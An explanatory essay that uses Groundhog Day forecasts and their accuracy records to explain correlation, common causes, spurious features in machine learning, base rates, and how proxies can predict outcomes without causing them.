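# Learning useful predictions from correlations without causal understanding: the Groundhog Day example

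## What does it mean to predict something without knowing its cause?

On Groundhog Day, 2 February, people in the United States and Canada watch whether a groundhog, a burrowing ground squirrel, sees its shadow when it leaves its den. If it does, they expect about six more weeks of winter, and if it doesn't, they expect an early spring. The date is also Candlemas, a Christian feast, and the Library of Congress' *Groundhog Day* (2022) includes verses about Candlemas weather that go back to 1523. In one from 1678, a fair and bright day means more winter and a rainy one means that winter has gone. German speakers believed that a badger that saw its shadow on that day would return to its hole for four more weeks, and immigrants to Pennsylvania replaced the badger with the groundhog. A storekeeper there recorded the rule in his diary in 1840, and the town of Punxsutawney dates its annual ceremony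 from 1887.

A person can use the Groundhog Day rule without believing that a shadow delays spring. The rule only requires that bright days in early February tend to be followed by late cold. The Punxsutawney groundhog's forecasts are poor, judging by NOAA's *Groundhog Day Forecasts and Climate History*, which compares them with US national temperatures. But rules of the same kind work very well elsewhere, and much of machine learning consists of finding them automatically. A program searches past cases for whatever correlates with the outcome and uses it to make forecasts. Some of these forecasts stay accurate for years, while others fail as soon as conditions change, and a good score on past cases is not enough to tell which will last.

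### Learning to predict from past cases

Suppose a town has recorded each year whether there was a shadow and whether a long winter followed. The shadow is a feature, meaning information available when the forecast is due. The winter is the outcome. A predictor is a rule that uses features to forecast an outcome nobody has observed yet. Learning a predictor means choosing a rule that fits the recorded pairs, which are called the training data.

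A single yes-or-no feature allows only four rules: always forecast a long winter, never forecast one, go with the shadow, or go against it. A photograph has many features, and the choice of rules is endless. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the training procedure finds.

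Since a rule can fit old records by luck, practitioners hold back some of the pairs, called test data, and try the finished rule on them. The rule's accuracy is the share of these forecasts that are right. Accuracy means little without the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs overall. In a desert town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says "dry" every morning is right 90% of the time without using any features.

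The test also has a weakness, because the training pairs and test pairs usually come from one shuffled set. Any regularity in the first is likely to be in the second, but the cases people later apply the rule to may come from somewhere else. If the town moves its ceremony under television lights, there will be a shadow every year, and a rule learned from the old record will forecast a long winter every time. This kind of change, between the data a predictor learned from and the data people use it on, is called a distribution shift. Luis Moneda (2021), in *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality*, repeats a remark by the machine-learning researcher Martin Arjovsky and his colleagues that people shuffle data but nature does not.

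None of this required anyone to know why the shadow and the winter go together. The reason still matters, because it determines how long the correlation will last.

### Where correlations come from

Two events are correlated when they happen together more often, or less often, than they would if they were unrelated. In symbols, P(A and B) differs from P(A) × P(B). *Epi 207*, a set of lecture slides by the epidemiologist Maria Glymour, lists the possible sources of a correlation: one thing causes the other (in either direction), the two share a common cause, the selection of cases produced the association, or it is random fluctuation. The groundhog example can illustrate each of these.

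Read literally, the legend could mean that the shadow causes a longer winter by frightening the groundhog back into its burrow. If so, putting a tarpaulin over the burrow to block the shadow would bring on spring.

The causation could also run backwards, with the winter affecting what is recorded about the shadow. Suppose the town clerk forgets to write anything down on 2 February each year and fills in the entry in April, from a memory influenced by how the winter turned out. The record will match the winters almost perfectly, but it can't help anyone make a prediction in February, because the entry depends on weather that hasn't happened yet.

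A common cause influences two things and so makes them vary together. It could make some sense of the Candlemas rhymes, since one persistent mass of cold, dry air could bring both a clear sky on 2 February and frost for weeks afterwards. The closest real parallel is the barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) uses to explain a principle proposed by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Mercury often drops before a storm because a fall in air pressure lowers the mercury and also brings the storm. The mercury itself has no effect on the weather. Reichenbach held that whenever two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and that the correlation disappears among cases where the common cause is the same. In his phrase, the cause "screens off" one effect from the other. For example, if the pressure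 falls and a broken barometer fails to register it, a storm is just as likely as it would be with a working one.

In Reichenbach's example, the leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company eat at the same restaurants. The food is tainted on one night in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on other nights. Given whether the food is tainted, the two illnesses are independent. Each actor is therefore ill on 17% of nights (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1). If the illnesses were independent overall, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights (0.17 × 0.17), but they are both ill on 7.3% (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01). So a manager who hears that the leading man is ill should raise the probability that the leading lady is ill from 17% to about 43% (0.073 / 0.17). That gives him reason to call her understudy, even though neither actor made the other sick.

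Selection is easier to overlook, because the correlation is really there in the data. Suppose that ear infections and throat infections are unrelated in the general population. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* explains that they will still be related among the patients of an ear, nose and throat clinic, because a patient whose ears are fine is more likely to have a bad throat, since something brought him there. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* describes the same effect in medical studies, where an association can appear among the participants but not in the population they came from if both variables affect who takes part. Selective memory can make the groundhog look accurate in the same way. Suppose the shadow predicts nothing, so that 50 forecasts out of 100 are right by luck, and the townspeople remember all the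 hits but forget half the misses. They will remember 75 forecasts, two thirds of them correct.

The remaining explanation is luck. A groundhog that is right half the time has one chance in 32 of being right five years running, so a hundred towns with such groundhogs should produce about three perfect five-year records, and those are the ones people will hear about. The statistician Udny Yule, whom Moneda quotes, called this type of correlation "simply a fluke" in 1926 and held that it would vanish if one could watch for long enough. This is mostly true, but trends complicate it. In an example by the philosopher Elliott Sober, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so years that are high for one tend to be high for the other, with no apparent common cause. According to the entry, this is not a probabilistic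 correlation, because successive years are not independent draws from a stable distribution. If both kept rising, another century of observations would do little to make the pattern disappear.

### What people mean by "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other, whether the correlation arose by chance or through a third variable. By this definition, the barometer's correlation with storms is spurious, even though sailors can use it to predict them.

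Machine-learning researchers tend to use the word "spurious" differently. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), starts from the statistical meaning but calls features spurious because their link with the outcome tends to change when the data change. Its formal definition also describes such a feature as "non-predictive" of the outcome. That can't be right for the training data, where the feature is a problem because it predicts the outcome very well.

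Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to find out what researchers object to when they call a correlation spurious. Only 12 of the papers, or 4%, relied on a causal definition. The other uses fell under four complaints, and a 2018 study of chest X-rays shows how they differ. John Zech and his colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in scans from three American hospitals. They found that it had picked up on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's placement varied slightly between hospitals, so its position indicated which hospital a scan came from and therefore how common pneumonia was there.

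The most common complaint, made in 44% of the papers, is that a rule will not generalise. The token rule has this problem because a fourth hospital will put its tokens somewhere else. Irrelevance is the complaint in 36% of the papers, and the token is irrelevant in that it is not part of anybody's lungs. Harm appears in 28%, and here it would be a patient with the wrong diagnosis. The complaint in 18% is that the reasoning is unlike a human's, and no radiologist would diagnose pneumonia from a token. The figures overlap because a paper can make several of these complaints. The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight, since they depend on how Bell and Wang sorted passages that were often loosely worded, but the sorting can't explain the near absence of causal definitions.

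All four complaints apply to the token, but in other cases only some of them do. Most nurses are women, so an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman is relying on a stable fact, but Bell and Wang note that people could still rightly criticise it for reinforcing a stereotype. A diagnostic system that outperforms doctors may well do so by reasoning as no doctor would, and its makers would count that as success. Relevance depends on the intended task. Flowers often appear in photographs of insects, and researchers have called them spurious because a flower is not part of an insect, but looking for flowers first is a good way to find insects.

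The complaint that a rule doesn't generalise is incomplete until someone names the conditions to which it should generalise. Every correlation fails under some conceivable change, so if a spurious correlation were just one that can fail, all correlations would be spurious.

### Spurious and dependable

A correlation that is spurious in the statistical sense may still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the brightness of the night, so the correlation between them is spurious. But someone could still use the brightness of the night to predict the tides reasonably well, this year and next.

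A correlation lasts as long as whatever produces it stays in place. When a feature and an outcome share a common cause, the feature keeps predicting the outcome as long as the cause still affects both. Such a feature is a proxy, meaning that it predicts the outcome because it is connected to the outcome's cause, without being that cause. A correlation produced by selection can also be dependable, but only within the selected group. A doctor at the ear, nose and throat clinic can keep expecting a bad throat in a patient with healthy ears, as long as she doesn't apply the rule to people in the street. A fluke has nothing to sustain it. The statistical sense of "spurious" covers both the fluke and the moonlight correlation, which is reasonable for someone studying causes but not much use to someone who only wants a forecast.

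A proxy can fail because either of its links can break. On a cloudy night, the brightness of the sky is a poor guide to the moon, and so to the tide. A shortcut is a learned rule that does well on data like its training data but fails when conditions differ. A rule that relies on a proxy becomes a shortcut when a change in conditions breaks one of the proxy's links.

### An invented groundhog

The real groundhog has a poor record of prediction, so the example below uses an invented one whose shadow carries some information about the coming weather. Every number in the example is made up.

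In the invented town, each year has either a cold or a mild weather pattern, each with probability 0.5. The pattern affects both whether the groundhog has a shadow on 2 February and whether a long winter follows.

| Weather pattern | Probability of the pattern | Probability of a shadow | Probability of a long winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Mild | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The shadow has no effect on the winter. Among years with the same pattern, a long winter is exactly as likely with a shadow as without one, so the pattern screens off the shadow from the winter, just as air pressure screens off a barometer reading from a storm. The townspeople never see the pattern, but they can see the shadow, and they have a record of whether each past year had a shadow and what kind of winter followed.

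## Does the groundhog's forecast carry any information about the weather?

The invented groundhog's shadow carries information because the example's numbers were made up that way. Testing real groundhogs requires comparing their forecasts with the weather that followed, which first requires a definition of an early spring. People have used flowering dates, the temperature in March, and the temperatures of February and March together. A groundhog can do well on one measure and badly on another.

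Ross, Grow and colleagues (2021) made the widest comparison in *Broadscale Assessment of Groundhog (Marmota monax) Predictions of Spring Onset*, using 530 forecasts from 33 places. Earlier checks had used signs of spring such as changes in snowfall, which are of little use in the South, as Mulvaney (2022) explains in *It's official*. Ross and colleagues needed a sign that worked in both Georgia and Canada, so they chose the flowering of the Carolina spring beauty, which blooms briefly and early over much of the groundhog's range. They estimated from the local climate when it would have flowered in each place each year, and compared that date with the local forecast. They excluded stuffed groundhogs, hand puppets, and animals said to whisper their forecast to a handler instead of looking for their shadow.

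The forecasts were right exactly 50% of the time. Punxsutawney Phil, the most famous groundhog, scored 52%, and Wiarton Willie in Ontario scored 54%. Essex Ed, Stonewall Jackson and Chuckles were right more than 70% of the time, while Buckeye Chuck, Dunkirk Dave and Holland Huckleberry were wrong more than 70% of the time. None of the individual records was statistically significant.

Three very good groundhogs and three very bad ones are about what luck would produce. Phil and Willie account for more than 150 of the forecasts, so the other 31 animals had about 12 each. A fair coin tossed 12 times is right at least 9 times with probability 0.073. On average, about two of 31 such coins would score above 70% and about two below 30%. This calculation is rough because some records are longer than others, but it suggests that skill explains little of the difference between the animals.

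If the 530 forecasts were independent, the margin of error on the overall 50% would be about four percentage points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because a warm spring tends to arrive in many towns at once. The forecasts could have slight skill, but too little to help anyone decide when to plant.

### The groundhog that scored 85%

NOAA, the US government's weather and climate agency, got a much less even result when it ranked 19 forecasters on their records from 2005 to 2024. It included only forecasters that had at least 20 years' experience and were still active in 2024, and it judged them all by the average US temperature in March.

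Staten Island Chuck, who lives in a New York zoo, came first with 85%. General Beauregard Lee of Georgia scored 80%. Lander Lil, a bronze statue of a prairie dog in Wyoming, came third with 75%. Phil came 17th with 35%, behind three stuffed groundhogs and a West Virginian animal called Concord Charlie that nobody has ever seen.

A groundhog's score depends heavily on how its forecasts are judged. Buckeye Chuck scored 55% in NOAA's ranking and Dunkirk Dave 50%, although both had been wrong more than 70% of the time when Ross and colleagues judged them by flowering dates. Phil scored 52% by flowering dates but only 35% in NOAA's ranking. The two studies cover different years, which partly explains the differences, but NOAA also compared forecasts with temperatures across the whole country, while Ross and colleagues looked at spring near each groundhog's burrow.

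An update from Weatherzone (2026) covers 2006–2025 and puts Phil's accuracy at 38%. It also uses March temperatures, but it drops the seven years in which March was close to normal, so the score comes from 13 years, of which Phil got five right. NOAA compares Phil's forecasts with national temperatures in both February and March, and puts his accuracy at 30% for the ten years to 2024. None of these figures is wrong, but each means little without the criterion used to calculate it.

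### Was Chuck lucky?

An 85% score over 20 years means 17 correct forecasts. A fair coin does at least that well with probability 0.0013. But Chuck is famous for coming first out of 19 forecasters, and the best of 19 is more likely to score this high by luck than a single forecaster is. The probability that at least one of 19 independent coins gets 17 or more right is 1 − (1 − 0.0013)^19, or about 2.4%.

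That is still small, and the record of the runner-up, General Beauregard Lee, makes it harder to attribute the ranking to chance. His 80% is 16 correct forecasts out of 20. If 19 forecasters guessed by tossing fair coins, two or more would score at least that well only about 0.6% of the time.

So the forecasters probably weren't behaving like fair coins. Some of them could have had skill, but they could also have favoured one forecast over the other. Fair coins would have independent scores even if they were all forecasting the same 20 Marches, whereas forecasters who favour one forecast have correlated scores. If most of the Marches are warm, everyone who usually says "early spring" will do well, and everyone who usually says "more winter" will do badly.

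Chuck's handlers announced an early spring in 17 of the 19 years from 2008 to 2026. The exceptions were 2014 and 2026.

### A rule that always says "early spring"

The obvious baseline for judging Chuck's forecasts is to predict an early spring every year. From 2008 to 2024, within NOAA's period, Chuck's forecasts differed from this baseline only once, in 2014. Their scores over those 17 years therefore can't differ by more than one correct forecast, regardless of the weather.

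Chuck was wrong three times in 20 years, so at least 13 of his 16 early-spring forecasts between 2008 and 2024 must have been right. At least 13 of those 17 Marches were therefore warm, and the sign would have been right at least 76% of the time.

Warm Marches are common in these rankings because NOAA's reports compare each month with the 20th-century average, and more years exceed that average as the climate warms. March 2024, for example, was 3.5°F above it. Professional forecasters benefit from this too. Stephen Baxter, a meteorologist at the National Weather Service, told Business Insider that the agency's seasonal forecasts were about 70% right. According to the article, forecasting had become easier because recent temperatures had been above the 1981–2010 baseline every year.

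Phil's handlers, by contrast, usually announce more winter. WABC's *NYC's Staten Island Chuck sees his shadow* (2026) gives 108 forecasts of more winter and 21 of an early spring, while CBS News' *Video shows Punxsutawney Phil see his shadow* (2026) gives 109 and 28. Depending on the count, roughly 80% to 85% of Phil's forecasts have been for more winter.

It is possible to work out what this habit would score if the forecasts had nothing to do with the weather. Let w be the share of forecasts that say "winter" and b the share of years in which a long winter follows. An uninformed forecaster is right when both happen to be winter or both happen to be spring, so the expected accuracy is

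w × b + (1 − w) × (1 − b).

If half of all years have long winters, the expected accuracy is 50% for any value of w. If only one year in six has a long winter, someone who says "winter" 84% of the time, as Phil's handlers have over the long run, can expect to be right about 27% of the time. Always saying "winter" would score 17%, and always saying "early spring" would score 83%. A forecaster can therefore do much worse than a coin flip just by continuing to forecast an outcome that has become rarer.

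### Accuracy and information

The one-in-six figure comes from Phil's recent record. CBS News lists whether NOAA judged each of his forecasts from 2013 to 2024 right or wrong, based on temperatures in February and March. Since a wrong forecast of a long winter means that spring came early, these judgments also show which season followed. By this count, there were ten early springs and two long winters (2014 and 2019). The table compares these outcomes with Phil's and Chuck's forecasts.

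| Forecast, 2013–2024 | Early spring followed | Long winter followed |
|---|---|---|
| Phil: more winter | 6 | 1 |
| Phil: early spring | 4 | 1 |
| Chuck: more winter | 0 | 1 |
| Chuck: early spring | 10 | 1 |

Phil was right in five of the 12 years, or 42%. The formula above gives 44% for an uninformed forecaster who says "winter" as often as Phil did, in seven of the 12 years, so his poor score is close to what he would get by guessing at that rate.

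A forecast, however accurate, carries information only if a long winter is more likely after one forecast than after the other. In the two rows for Phil, an early spring followed six of his seven winter forecasts (86%) and four of his five early-spring forecasts (80%). This gap is so small that one season turning out differently could have reversed it. Someone who heard either forecast should have expected an early spring.

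Whether the forecast carries information depends on how often the same outcome follows each type of forecast, not on how often each type is right. Live Science's *Punxsutawney Phil predicts a long winter this Groundhog Day* quotes a meteorologist who found that Phil was right in seven of his 15 early-spring forecasts, or 47%, and concluded that he was "much more likely to be right" when he predicted a short winter. The gap is larger in the table, where 80% of early-spring forecasts and 14% of winter forecasts were right. But ten of the 12 years had early springs, so even random early-spring forecasts would tend to be right more often than random winter ones.

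Chuck was right in 11 of the 12 years (92%), and the sign outside the zoo would have been right in ten (83%). The difference is Chuck's correct forecast of a long winter in 2014, when Phil also forecast winter. If Chuck's handlers had picked one of the 12 years at random for a winter forecast, they would have had a 1/6 chance of picking one of the two long winters, so the table offers only weak evidence of skill.

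A forecast can therefore be highly accurate while carrying very little information. A forecast with low accuracy can also be informative. If a groundhog were wrong every year, its accuracy would be 0%, but its town could always predict correctly by expecting the opposite of its forecast.

The 2026 season is unlikely to settle the question. Both Chuck and Phil forecast more winter. By mid-March, Axios' *Punxsy Phil's 2026 prediction* (2026) judged Phil mostly right for his own area, though winter lasted closer to four more weeks than six. But the first half of March was over 11°F warmer than usual in Pittsburgh, and warmer than usual in nearly every US region. People in Pennsylvania could reasonably call the forecast a success, even though it would probably count as a failure in a ranking based on national March temperatures. Conditions often differ between regions. On Groundhog Day, the USA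 National Phenology Network's *2026 Heat Accumulation vs Rodent Prognostication* (2026) showed the season running ahead of schedule in much of the West and behind in the East.

### Betting against Phil

If Phil is right only 35% of the time, predicting the opposite should be right 65% of the time, because there are only two possible forecasts. UGA Extension suggested this to readers of its University of Georgia climate blog in a year when the figure was 40%. But the arithmetic doesn't establish that the groundhog contributes anything to the improved score, and two imaginary towns show why.

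In the first town, the handlers predict a long winter every year, and 35% of years have one, so they are right 35% of the time. A resident who assumes the opposite will expect an early spring every year and be right 65% of the time, but he could make the same guess every year without a groundhog.

In the second town, half the years have long winters and the handlers forecast more winter half the time. Over 200 years, a long winter follows 35 of the 100 winter forecasts and 65 of the 100 early-spring forecasts, so these handlers are also right 35% of the time. Reversed, their forecasts would be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for any constant guess. The forecasts therefore carry information about the weather, although the handlers interpret it the wrong way round.

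Phil's record looks much more like the first town's. The opposite of his forecast would have been right in seven of the 12 years from 2013 to 2024 (58%), which is more often than Phil was right but less often than the sign outside the zoo. To improve on the sign, his forecasts would have to identify some years in which a long winter was more likely than an early spring. They didn't, since a large majority of springs were early whichever forecast he made.

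### Who decides whether there was a shadow?

"Phil saw his shadow" may not describe something that happened in Punxsutawney, though the comparisons so far assume it does. CBS News reports that at the 2026 ceremony, the president of the local Groundhog Club's Inner Circle knocked on the burrow and spoke to Phil in "Groundhogese". The vice president then read a scroll announcing "a shadow here on my ground". According to the blog Why Evolution Is True, the sky was overcast at the time, so there was no shadow to see.

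In an earlier year, UGA Extension also remarked that Phil had officially seen his shadow while all of Pennsylvania was under cloud. Fullervision, a website whose author calls himself a meteorologist, cites the Stormfax Almanac's 20-year record of conditions at Punxsutawney, in which Phil officially saw his shadow despite cloud, rain or snow in two thirds of cases. It also claims that the Inner Circle decides the result beforehand. The site is openly hostile to the tradition and its figure is second-hand, but the scroll makes the claim about the Inner Circle easy to believe.

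Neighbouring groundhogs don't always agree. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that of two forecasters in the Lancaster area that morning, M.T. Parker saw a shadow and Mount Joy Minnie didn't. Patchy clouds could explain the difference, but it is also what one would expect if each town's officials chose their forecast independently.

Phil's record therefore contains a committee's announcements, not measurements of the sky. Even if clear skies on 2 February really were followed by long winters, the connection wouldn't appear in Phil's forecasts if the committee ignored the sky. Ross and colleagues required a forecast to be based on an announced shadow, but the announcement may not match the actual conditions. Their 50% is good evidence that the ceremonies don't forecast spring, but much weaker evidence about whether the sky does.

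The groundhog itself probably adds no information. Michael Rennie, who worked on the study with Ross, told Your Borderland that Groundhog Day falls a full month before groundhogs typically come out of hibernation, so the ceremony is unrelated to any ability they might have to detect spring. Wild groundhogs that emerge on their own could be more informative. The Library of Congress' *Can a groundhog's shadow really predict if there will be six more weeks of winter?* concludes that it can't, but adds that seeing groundhogs out and about might indicate that winter is almost over.

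The remaining possible source of information is the sky. The Candlemas rhymes link a bright day with more winter, and a lasting mass of cold, dry air could explain this. Fullervision argues that a shadow should instead mean an early spring, because most places have more sunshine in the warmer seasons. A sunny day in February is therefore more likely to belong to a mild weather pattern, and spring should come early if that pattern persists. In both accounts, the shadow and the later temperatures have a common cause, but the correlation runs in opposite directions. Fullervision offers no data for its account, and the age of the rhymes is not evidence for theirs.

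One could use weather records to decide between them, by comparing temperatures in the six weeks after clear and cloudy mornings on 2 February, using cloud cover measured at weather stations over many years and in many places. The comparison would have to treat each region separately, since a clear sky could come with different weather in Georgia than in Ontario. It would also have to allow for the warming trend. Otherwise, whichever kind of morning had become more common in recent, warmer years would seem to predict warmer weather. Neither NOAA's rankings nor the study by Ross and colleagues makes this comparison, because both use the handlers' announcements rather than measured cloud cover.

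## When does a signal with no causal effect give a good prediction?

In the high Andes of Peru and Bolivia, farmers forecast the rains from how clear the sky is before dawn on certain days in June. They look for the Pleiades, a small cluster of stars. If the cluster looks bright, they expect early, plentiful rain and a good potato harvest. If it looks dim, they expect late, light rain and delay planting. *Science And Folklore Converge In Andean Weather Forecasts Based On The Stars* (Sternlof, 2000) describes this custom and how researchers tested it by comparing cloud records with the weather that followed, as one would have to do for the Candlemas rhymes.

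The researchers compared high cloud over the central Andes in June with rainfall from October to February and with the potato harvest. They used satellite data on cloud and water vapour, according to UC Davis' *Andean Farmers Accurately Time Rains, Planting, By The Stars*. The common cause was El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. While an El Niño is developing, thin, nearly transparent cloud dims the stars in June, and a hot, dry growing season follows four to eight months later.

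The stars have no effect on the rain, but farmers can use them to predict it without having heard of El Niño. Sternlof reports that the method works reasonably well and that farmers have relied on it for at least 400 years. He gives no accuracy figure, so it is hard to tell how much they gain over planting at the usual time every year. The invented groundhog example includes numbers for a forecast with the same structure.

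### The best available forecast

Which forecast is best depends on how one scores the errors. Suppose a long winter counts as 1 and an early spring as 0, and the forecaster names a number q between them. The penalty is the squared difference between q and what happens. Among years with the same features, a long winter follows with probability p, so the expected penalty is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)².

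The term p × (1 − p) doesn't depend on q, so the forecaster can't reduce it. The other term is zero when q equals p, so the best forecast is p, the average of the ones and zeros over all years with those features. Under squared error, the best forecast of rainfall, temperature or any other quantity is likewise the average outcome among cases with the same features.

If the forecaster must name one outcome and is scored only on the share of correct forecasts, the best choice is the outcome that is more likely given the features.

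Neither definition involves causes. The forecaster only needs to know how often long winters follow shadows, and that frequency could be the same whether the shadow lengthened the winter or one mass of cold air produced both. As long as the world doesn't change, someone who already knows every such frequency can't improve any forecast by learning what causes the same features.

The average outcome doesn't have to rise or fall steadily with the feature, either. For example, Bell and Wang would use moonlight to predict tides. Tides have their widest range around full moon and new moon, so the brightest and darkest nights both have large tides, while nights with a half moon have small ones. A straight line fitted to brightness and tidal range would miss most of this pattern. Averaging the tidal range at each level of brightness would capture it and give someone without an almanac a decent forecast.

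### What the shadow is worth

In the invented town, cold and mild patterns are equally common. A shadow appears in 70% of cold years and 30% of mild ones, so half of all years have one. Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of the evidence given a cause into the probability of the cause given the evidence, gives

P(cold | shadow) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7.

A long winter follows 80% of cold patterns and 20% of mild ones. The probability of a long winter is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 after a shadow and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 after no shadow. Predicting a long winter only after a shadow is therefore right 62% of the time, both in years with a shadow and in years without one.

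| What the town knows | Probability it gives a long winter | Accuracy | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| The shadow | 0.62 or 0.38 | 62% | 0.236 |
| The weather pattern | 0.8 or 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |

How well the shadow predicts depends on the scoring method. By the number of correct forecasts, it gives 40% of the improvement over guessing that knowing the pattern would give. By squared error, it gives only 16%, because a forecast of 62% is usually on the right side of 50% but never far from it.

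The shadow is a weak predictor of a long winter because it is an imperfect sign of the weather pattern, which is itself an imperfect sign of how long winter will last. Seeing a shadow instead of none raises the probability of a cold pattern by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7. A cold pattern instead of a mild one raises the probability of a long winter by 0.6. Multiplying the two gives 0.24, the difference between the probability of a long winter after a shadow (0.62) and after no shadow (0.38). Even if the shadow revealed the pattern perfectly, the town would still be wrong in one year out of five, because the pattern doesn't fully determine how long winter lasts.

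### Which variables are worth knowing

A causal graph can help forecasters choose which features to use. Each point in the graph is a variable, and an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it directly affects. According to *Directed Acyclic Graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues, 2020), the variables that matter for predicting an outcome are its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. These variables make up the outcome's Markov blanket. Once a forecaster knows their values, no other variable in the graph improves the prediction.

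A direct effect of something can be as useful for predicting it as a direct cause. For example, Alzheimer's disease raises the level of tau protein in the spinal fluid, so doctors can use a high level to detect the disease. Even missing data can be an informative effect. Shmueli (2010) points out in *To Explain or to Predict?* that missing entries in a company's financial statements can help predict fraudulent reporting, although in most statistical work a missing entry is only a nuisance.

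Knowing the other causes of an outcome's effects can improve a prediction of the outcome, even when those causes are unrelated to it. Suppose a man wakes to a wet lawn and wonders whether it rained. The sprinkler has no influence on rain, and knowing whether it ran wouldn't help him by itself. But if he learns that it ran all night, the wet grass becomes much weaker evidence of rain, so he can judge better using both facts than using the grass alone.

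The result comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Causality-based Feature Selection* (2019) states it under an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out, for example, two influences that cancel exactly and leave no correlation. Piccininni and colleagues also assume that the candidate features include everything relevant to the causal processes around the outcome, which real datasets seldom come close to doing.

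Piccininni and colleagues tested the idea on 100,000 simulated datasets, each with 10,000 observations of 25 variables connected by a random causal graph. They picked one variable as the outcome and predicted it from various subsets of the other 24. The blanket contained four variables on average. They scored each model on calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. Over the datasets where they could score every method, the average error was 0.0196 for the blanket, 0.0198 for all 24 variables and 0.0221 for the direct causes alone. In more than a third of the 100,000 datasets, the outcome had no direct causes among the variables, so a model restricted to causes would have had no features.

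These differences are small, and calibration is an odd measure for this purpose. Half the winters in the invented town are long, so someone who says "50%" every year is perfectly calibrated. Someone who says 62% after a shadow and 38% otherwise is also perfectly calibrated, but knows more. The mathematics is the better reason to believe in the blanket, and the simulation is a check that ordinary regression can use it.

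The shadow is not in the winter's Markov blanket, which in the invented town consists of the weather pattern alone. It is useful only because the townspeople can't observe that pattern. They also have to predict on 2 February, so they can't use a pond still frozen in late March, even though it is a direct effect of a long winter and would be an excellent feature. Shmueli makes the same point about timing with wine. The barrel helps to explain a wine's quality afterwards, but it can't help to predict that quality while the grapes are still on the vine and nobody has chosen a barrel. Forecasters have to rely on causes and proxies, because the outcome's effects haven't happened yet.

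### Proxies for a badly measured cause

If the townspeople could observe the weather pattern directly, they could stop watching the groundhog, because its shadow would not improve their prediction of the winter once they knew the pattern. Similarly, a sailor who knew the exact air pressure would not need a barometer, and someone who knew the phase of the moon from an almanac would not need to look at the night sky to estimate the tide.

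Exact measurements are rare, though. Suppose the town buys an instrument that identifies the pattern correctly in 80% of years, and suppose its mistakes have nothing to do with the shadow. After a reading of "cold", the probability of a long winter is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If there is also a shadow, the probability that the pattern really is cold rises to

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.90,

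and the probability of a long winter rises to 0.74. Without a shadow, it falls to 0.58. The groundhog is still worth consulting, because the shadow carries some information about whether the instrument is wrong this year. For the same reason, two barometers are better than one, as long as they don't share a fault. The Andean farmers also combine several signs. Depending on the village, they may consider the cluster's brightness, its apparent size, the date on which it first appears and the position of its brightest star, all of which depend on how clear the air is.

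Whether the improvement shows up depends on the score. Adding the shadow to the instrument reading lowers the expected squared error slightly, from 0.218 to 0.211. Accuracy stays at 68%, because after a "cold" reading a long winter is more likely with or without a shadow. This is why a theorem in *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015), which equates the best sets of features with Markov blankets, requires a score that reaches its maximum only when the stated probabilities are accurate, as well as a learning method flexible enough to represent any pattern of probabilities. Accuracy is not such a score, because a town can maximise it with probabilities that are badly off, as long as they fall on the right side of one half.

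Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated a similar situation with ice cream. On hot days people buy more ice cream, and more people drown in swimming pools. Over 120 simulated days, ice cream sales and pool deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. When they instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, in which only 40% of the variation reflected the actual heat, a correlation of 0.33 remained.

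Westfall and Yarkoni meant this as a warning to social scientists, who often take such a leftover correlation as proof that a variable matters in its own right. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the leftover correlation was statistically significant 92% of the time, even though ice cream never had any effect. A lifeguard planning her rota with only a rough impression of the heat could still use the ice cream figures to improve her forecast, although closing the ice cream stand would not save any lives.

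### How a wrong model can beat the true one

Proxies make up for causes that nobody has measured well. It seems natural to suppose that a forecaster with good measurements of all the real causes should use all of them, but even that is not always right. Shmueli, a statistician, contrasts models built to test causal explanations with models built to predict new cases, and shows that the true model can be the worse predictor. Her argument starts from a standard result that splits the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

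expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance.

Noise is the variation in the outcome that would remain even if we knew the true formula exactly. Bias is the error that comes from using a model with the wrong form, and it would remain even if we averaged the model's forecasts over many datasets. Estimation variance arises because we fit the model to only one limited dataset, and a different sample would have produced somewhat different numbers in the formula and so a different forecast.

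Someone testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, but a forecaster wants to minimize total prediction error and may accept some bias in return for a larger cut in estimation variance.

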